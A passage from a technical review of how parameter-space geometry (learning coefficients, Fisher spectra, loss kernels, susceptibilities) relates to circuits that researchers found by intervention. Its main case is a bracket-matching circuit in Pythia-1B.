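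The last assumption is especially doubtful near zero training loss, where the account of grokking applies. Gradient noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. With squared error and no weight decay, a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on each one, so this noise disappears, but the sampler used to estimate the LLC keeps adding noise of a fixed strength.

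A related objection is that Watanabe's theory predicts how the preferred solution changes as the number of examples grows, while grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues. Cullen and colleagues accept this distinction. They use λ to rank solutions and attribute the timing of the move between them to training dynamics, and they say that a complete theoretical connection between the two remains open.

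The coefficient can also be useful without the Bayesian theory, since the volume law describes the loss landscape. But λ describes the limit as ε goes to zero, where an almost flat direction counts as much as a sharply curved one. With 50,000 examples and a curvature of 10⁻⁸, a weight could vary by about 45 before the data noticeably constrained it, yet the direction still adds 1/2 to λ. An estimate at a finite temperature treats such a direction as flat, which may be more relevant in practice, but the result depends on the temperature and the tether.

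Because of this dependence, Cullen and colleagues keep the sampler's settings fixed and interpret only relative changes. This makes runs easier to compare, but a fixed tether can still hide more directions at one checkpoint than at another as the curvatures change. Repeating the estimates at several tether strengths, as Cai did, shows whether a trend depends on the strength chosen.

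## Comparing parameter geometry with circuits found by intervention

A network's learning coefficient or Fisher spectrum can change when the network learns something, but the change doesn't show which components learned it, or what they learned. To test whether geometry helps with interpretability, researchers need a circuit already identified by intervening on the network, which they can compare with the geometry of each component's parameters, measured separately. In the most detailed test so far, on a billion-parameter language model, the two partly agreed, but much of the agreement came from changes that affect the whole model at once.

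### The learning coefficient of one component

The refined LLC is the LLC computed while varying only one component's parameters, such as those of one attention head, or while measuring the loss on only one kind of data. In the regression y = ax₁ + bx₂, for example, λ is 1 when both a and b can vary, and 1/2 when only a can. If both can vary but x₂ is zero throughout the chosen data, b has no effect, and λ is again 1/2.

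Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the refined LLC to the attention heads of small transformers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the refined LLC separated the roles of heads in models with known mechanisms. In larger language models, researchers had estimated the LLC only for whole models or for components whose roles had not been independently established.

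Two toy examples from Ji and colleagues show why a component's coefficient need not match its effect under intervention. In the first, the output is normally distributed with mean sw and variance 1, and the trained weight w is 1. The coefficient is 1/2 for every nonzero s, but setting the weight to zero changes the predictions by a divergence of s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10.

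In the second, the output is a + b − ab, and both weights are 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other serves as a backup, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Each weight alone has a coefficient of 0 and the pair has a coefficient of 1/2, so measuring one component at a time misses their shared role.

### The loss kernel and susceptibilities

The loss kernel compares inputs instead of components. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sample many parameter settings near a trained network, with the same kind of noisy, tethered process used to estimate the LLC. They record the loss on every input at each setting, then compute the covariance of the losses for each pair of inputs. Suppose one input has losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three settings. A second input with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the first, which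 suggests that the network uses the same weights for both. A third input with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0 with the first.

Adam and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. If the two tasks use separate weights, the covariance between them should be zero. The covariances between tasks were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of 10,000 inputs showed one cluster per task, plus a small one for dividing zero. But each task had its own input vocabulary, and therefore its own input weights, which could account for some of the separation. They acknowledge that they do not understand the model well enough to confirm that the mechanisms are independent.

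They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and placed dogs, other mammals, birds and insects in distinct regions. This arrangement roughly matches WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels. The structure was absent before training, and broad groups appeared before narrow ones as training progressed. The kernel therefore shows which inputs a network treats alike, but a person still has to work out what those inputs have in common.

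A susceptibility connects a component to the data. It measures how much a component's freedom to vary responds when one piece of text gets slightly more weight in the data. For component C and a token y that follows context x, it equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the rise in average loss when only C's parameters vary, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. The minus sign appears because giving a token more weight makes the sampler avoid settings that predict it badly.

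*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes Baker and colleagues' (2025) use of this measure on a two-layer language model with 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. The model contains an induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier, the circuit predicts "cat" after the next "the". Each token gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. After standardizing the values for each head, Baker and colleagues found that the second principal component separated the induction heads and their partners in the first layer from the other heads. This separation was consistent across random seeds, but less clean without standardization.

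### Changing the data to change the circuit

Patterning reverses this measurement. If a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by χ·dh, one can solve for the dh that should produce a desired structure. Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining the small language model with the loss on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models for each setting.

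Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a multiplier of 0, and formed earlier and more strongly with a multiplier of 2 or 4. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Removing the tokens also somewhat affected the susceptibilities for other patterns, including numbers and word endings.

This is causal evidence that the chosen tokens influence the circuit. It is weaker evidence for the geometry, because training does little to teach a network to continue repeated phrases when the loss excludes them. Comparing this selection with a simple rule, such as reweighting every repeated pair of tokens, could test what susceptibilities add.

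The second experiment targets the LLC directly. It trains transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using training data that two rules fit perfectly. Nested accepts only properly nested strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. Strings on which the rules disagree, such as ")(", appear only in the test set. Since both rules reach zero training loss, the free-energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC.

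Wang and Murfet looked for training strings with very different susceptibilities under the two rules, generated more strings of each type, and trained 100 new models on each modified dataset. Test accuracy is close to 1 for models that learned Nested and close to 0 for those that learned Equal-Count.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean test accuracy |
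|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, barely changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, more for Nested | 0.497 |

Both datasets changed the learned rule in the intended direction, but only the first changed the LLC as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the second change was too large for a linear approximation. The mismatch may also arise partly because susceptibility tracks the average of the original loss, whereas the LLC on new data uses the new loss. For example, if a model has a single parameter w with loss ½w², giving more weight to examples that make the loss steeper keeps the sampler closer to zero. The original loss then falls on average, so the susceptibility is negative, but with a tether, the estimated LLC rises slightly.

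The strings could also affect training for reasons unrelated to the LLC. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, so a network can reject them by counting carefully. In "almost equal" strings, the running count of closing parentheses is ahead of the count of opening ones more often than behind it, which may encourage a network to check the order. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can find influential training examples, but not that those examples affect training by changing the LLC.

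### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues compared geometry with a circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public checkpoints. Its 16 layers each contain eight attention heads and one MLP, or 144 components in total. The model had to predict the next closing bracket in strings with four types of bracket nested up to 16 deep. After "( [", for instance, the only correct prediction is "]".

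They chose this task because a known algorithm solves it. The algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closes the most recent one first. The final model's top prediction was the correct closer at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closers alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

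To find the circuit, the researchers removed the outputs of components, restored them until most of the performance returned, and traced how information passed between them. They identified 26 components in five stages:

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | All eight heads and the MLP in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs in layers 1 to 5 and three heads |
| Read which type of bracket must close | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
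| Convert that type into a closing bracket | The MLP in layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

They then checked these roles on new strings. When they removed the 24 directions that represent the stack from the outputs of the stack-writing components, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the stack information and does not merely contain it. Because the researchers found the circuit without using geometry, it can serve as an independent test of results from parameter geometry.

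### Separating curvature from higher-order terms

Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the checkpoint and those of the changed model. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum even in the middle of training. This avoids the negative estimates that Cai found on MNIST.

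They moved the weights in random directions, where a step of size r changes each weight by about r times the typical weight in its matrix. Averaging the divergence over each direction and its opposite cancels the odd-order terms and leaves

K(r) ≈ A·r² + B·r⁴.

Here A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix, and the quartic coefficient B describes how the loss departs from a parabola. Comparing two step sizes isolates B:

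B ≈ (K(r) − 4K(r/2)) / (¾r⁴).

For example, if K is 0.0102 at r = 0.1 and 0.0025125 at r = 0.05, the numerator is 0.00015 and B is 2. The quadratic terms cancel exactly, so calculating B does not require a separate estimate of A.

They also computed the Fisher eigenvalues μᵢ of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Summed over these eigenvalues, the earlier formula for a quadratic loss with a tether gives an LLC estimate of

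½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ),

where τ is the inverse temperature and r is now the spread that the tether allows. When τr² is small, this is proportional to the Fisher trace. When τr² is large, it counts the directions with curvature well above 1/(τr²), at about 1/2 each.

Near the checkpoint, the LLC estimate almost entirely reflected Fisher curvature because higher-order terms were very small. At r = 0.025, the average divergence differed from the quadratic prediction by a median of 0.04%. In a sample of 33 components, the quartic correction to the LLC estimate was about 0.03% at τr² = 10,000. Individual directions could still be degenerate, since their effect would be too small to see in an average over the millions of parameters in each component.

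The count also kept growing, roughly as (τr²)^0.6 between 10,000 and a million, because the eigenvalues have no gap between large and small. Ji and colleagues therefore could not read off a single value of λ at any temperature, so their count depends on the cutoff they chose.

### Does the geometry follow the circuit?

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates for the 144 components had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the effects of removing each component's output. On bracketed passages of natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. The LLC estimates had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the Fisher trace in both cases, so both comparisons were again tests of curvature.

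Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry and causal effect change at the same times during training. For each component, they correlated the changes in both between adjacent checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation between Fisher trace and causal effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. The median was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the others.

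A trend shared across the model could produce this result. Suppose that every component's Fisher trace and causal effect rise between two checkpoints and fall before the next. The two measurements would then correlate for each component, but one component's trace would also correlate with any other component's effect. To check for this, the researchers paired each component's geometry with the median effect of all components, and with the effect of another component chosen at random:

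| Measure | With its own effect | With the median effect | With a random component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a shared trend, because the Fisher trace follows the model's median effect almost as well as it follows the component's own. Some component-specific information remains. For 82% of components, the trace correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than it typically did with another component's. Training is the confounder, much as the learning rate was for trajectory dimension, and controlling for the loss and the training step did not remove the confounding.

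A component's Fisher trace also depends on the rest of the network. The researchers combined weights from earlier and later checkpoints into hybrid networks to measure how much each source contributed to changes in the trace. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change and earlier layers for 35%. The remaining 44% came mostly from later layers. A rising trace therefore does not mean that the component itself has learned something.

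The gain Fisher is specific to its component. It measures how sharply the predictions change when one multiplies the component's output by 1 + g, for g near zero. Removing the output is the same intervention with g = −1, so the correlation of 0.97 shows that small and large versions of one intervention usually agree. This is useful but not an independent link between geometry and function. Controlling for the gain Fisher reduced the correlation between the trace and the causal effect to 0.07.

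The count of constrained directions comes closer to such a link because it uses the component's whole Fisher spectrum. Its correlation with causal changes was 0.47 in the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 in the circuit components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component, once formed, grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain. For example, if a direction's curvature rises from 0.01 to 0.1 with τr² at one million, its contribution to the trace grows tenfold, while its contribution to the count stays just under 1/2. The count may help show when a component first becomes constrained, but it misses much of the growth that follows.

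The choice of units can change the apparent history of a component. One head in layer 14 helps to read the required bracket type. The table gives half its Fisher trace, with weight changes measured relative to the typical weights at either the final checkpoint or the current one:

| Units | Start of training | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
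| Current weights | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.050 |

The head ends about as constrained as it began in the first row, but becomes about fifty times more constrained in the second. The researchers prefer fixed units because a given step then means the same weight change at every checkpoint, which makes checkpoints comparable. However, when a component appears to develop still depends on the choice of units.

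### Why the standard sampler moved too far

In their first set of runs with the usual LLC estimator, Ji and colleagues used 160 steps of size 0.000025 for a single head, so noise alone moved each weight by about √(160 × 0.000025), or 0.063. Across all components, the median displacement they calculated was 2.6 times the typical weight in the matrix. When they sampled the whole model, its loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that results from assigning equal probability to all 50,304 tokens.

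With a loss that high, a rising LLC curve can be mistaken for growing complexity when it mostly reflects better performance. If every sample ruins the predictions to about the same degree, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the model's original loss, so it rises whenever the model improves. Over the 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the original loss.

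With the reference software's standard settings, all the chains still left the region where predictions stay nearly the same. Many estimates were negative because the sampler also trained the model on the bracket strings, which lowered its loss. Holding each weight within about 5% of its typical size required a tether so strong that the loss had almost no influence, and the samples were only random noise around the checkpoint. The researchers therefore set explicit limits on how much the predictions could change and discarded samples that exceeded them.

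Samples from farther away may still contain information. For single components, the original estimator tracked the development of a signal for the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a partial correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures did. But the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between adjacent checkpoints, so this too could be a slow shared trend. The loss kernel and susceptibilities rely on similar samplers, but were tested on much smaller networks. The Pythia-1B results therefore do not show that they have the same problem, but measuring how much their samples change the predictions would settle whether they do.

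### Shared roles and the names of computations

The eight heads in layer 0 are a real instance of the pattern in the hypothetical backup example. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct closer by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). A search for important parts of the model that used single-component geometry could therefore miss the group.

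Measuring pairs of components helps somewhat. Ji and colleagues calculated how much a small change in one component alters the model's response to a change in another. This quantity correlated weakly but repeatably with the extra effect of removing both together, beyond what the Fisher matrix captures. On three new sets of strings, the partial correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 for circuit pairs, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

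Even an accurate measurement of this kind would show only where parameters are constrained and when they became so. Two components with the same Fisher spectrum could perform different computations, such as tracking the stack and choosing a closing bracket. To identify a component's computation, a researcher needs a hypothesis about what the component represents and an intervention that tests it.

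Geometry can then help to check that hypothesis. Ji and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of the layer-14 head and recorded how its output changed. They used the model's output weights to define, in advance, three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets, and kept only the part of the output change along those directions. That part alone changed the predictions 67% as much as the full change did, compared with 3% to 4% for random sets of 94 directions. On natural text, the same three directions gave only 5%, so even for this head the label fits the bracket task much better than the head's general behavior.
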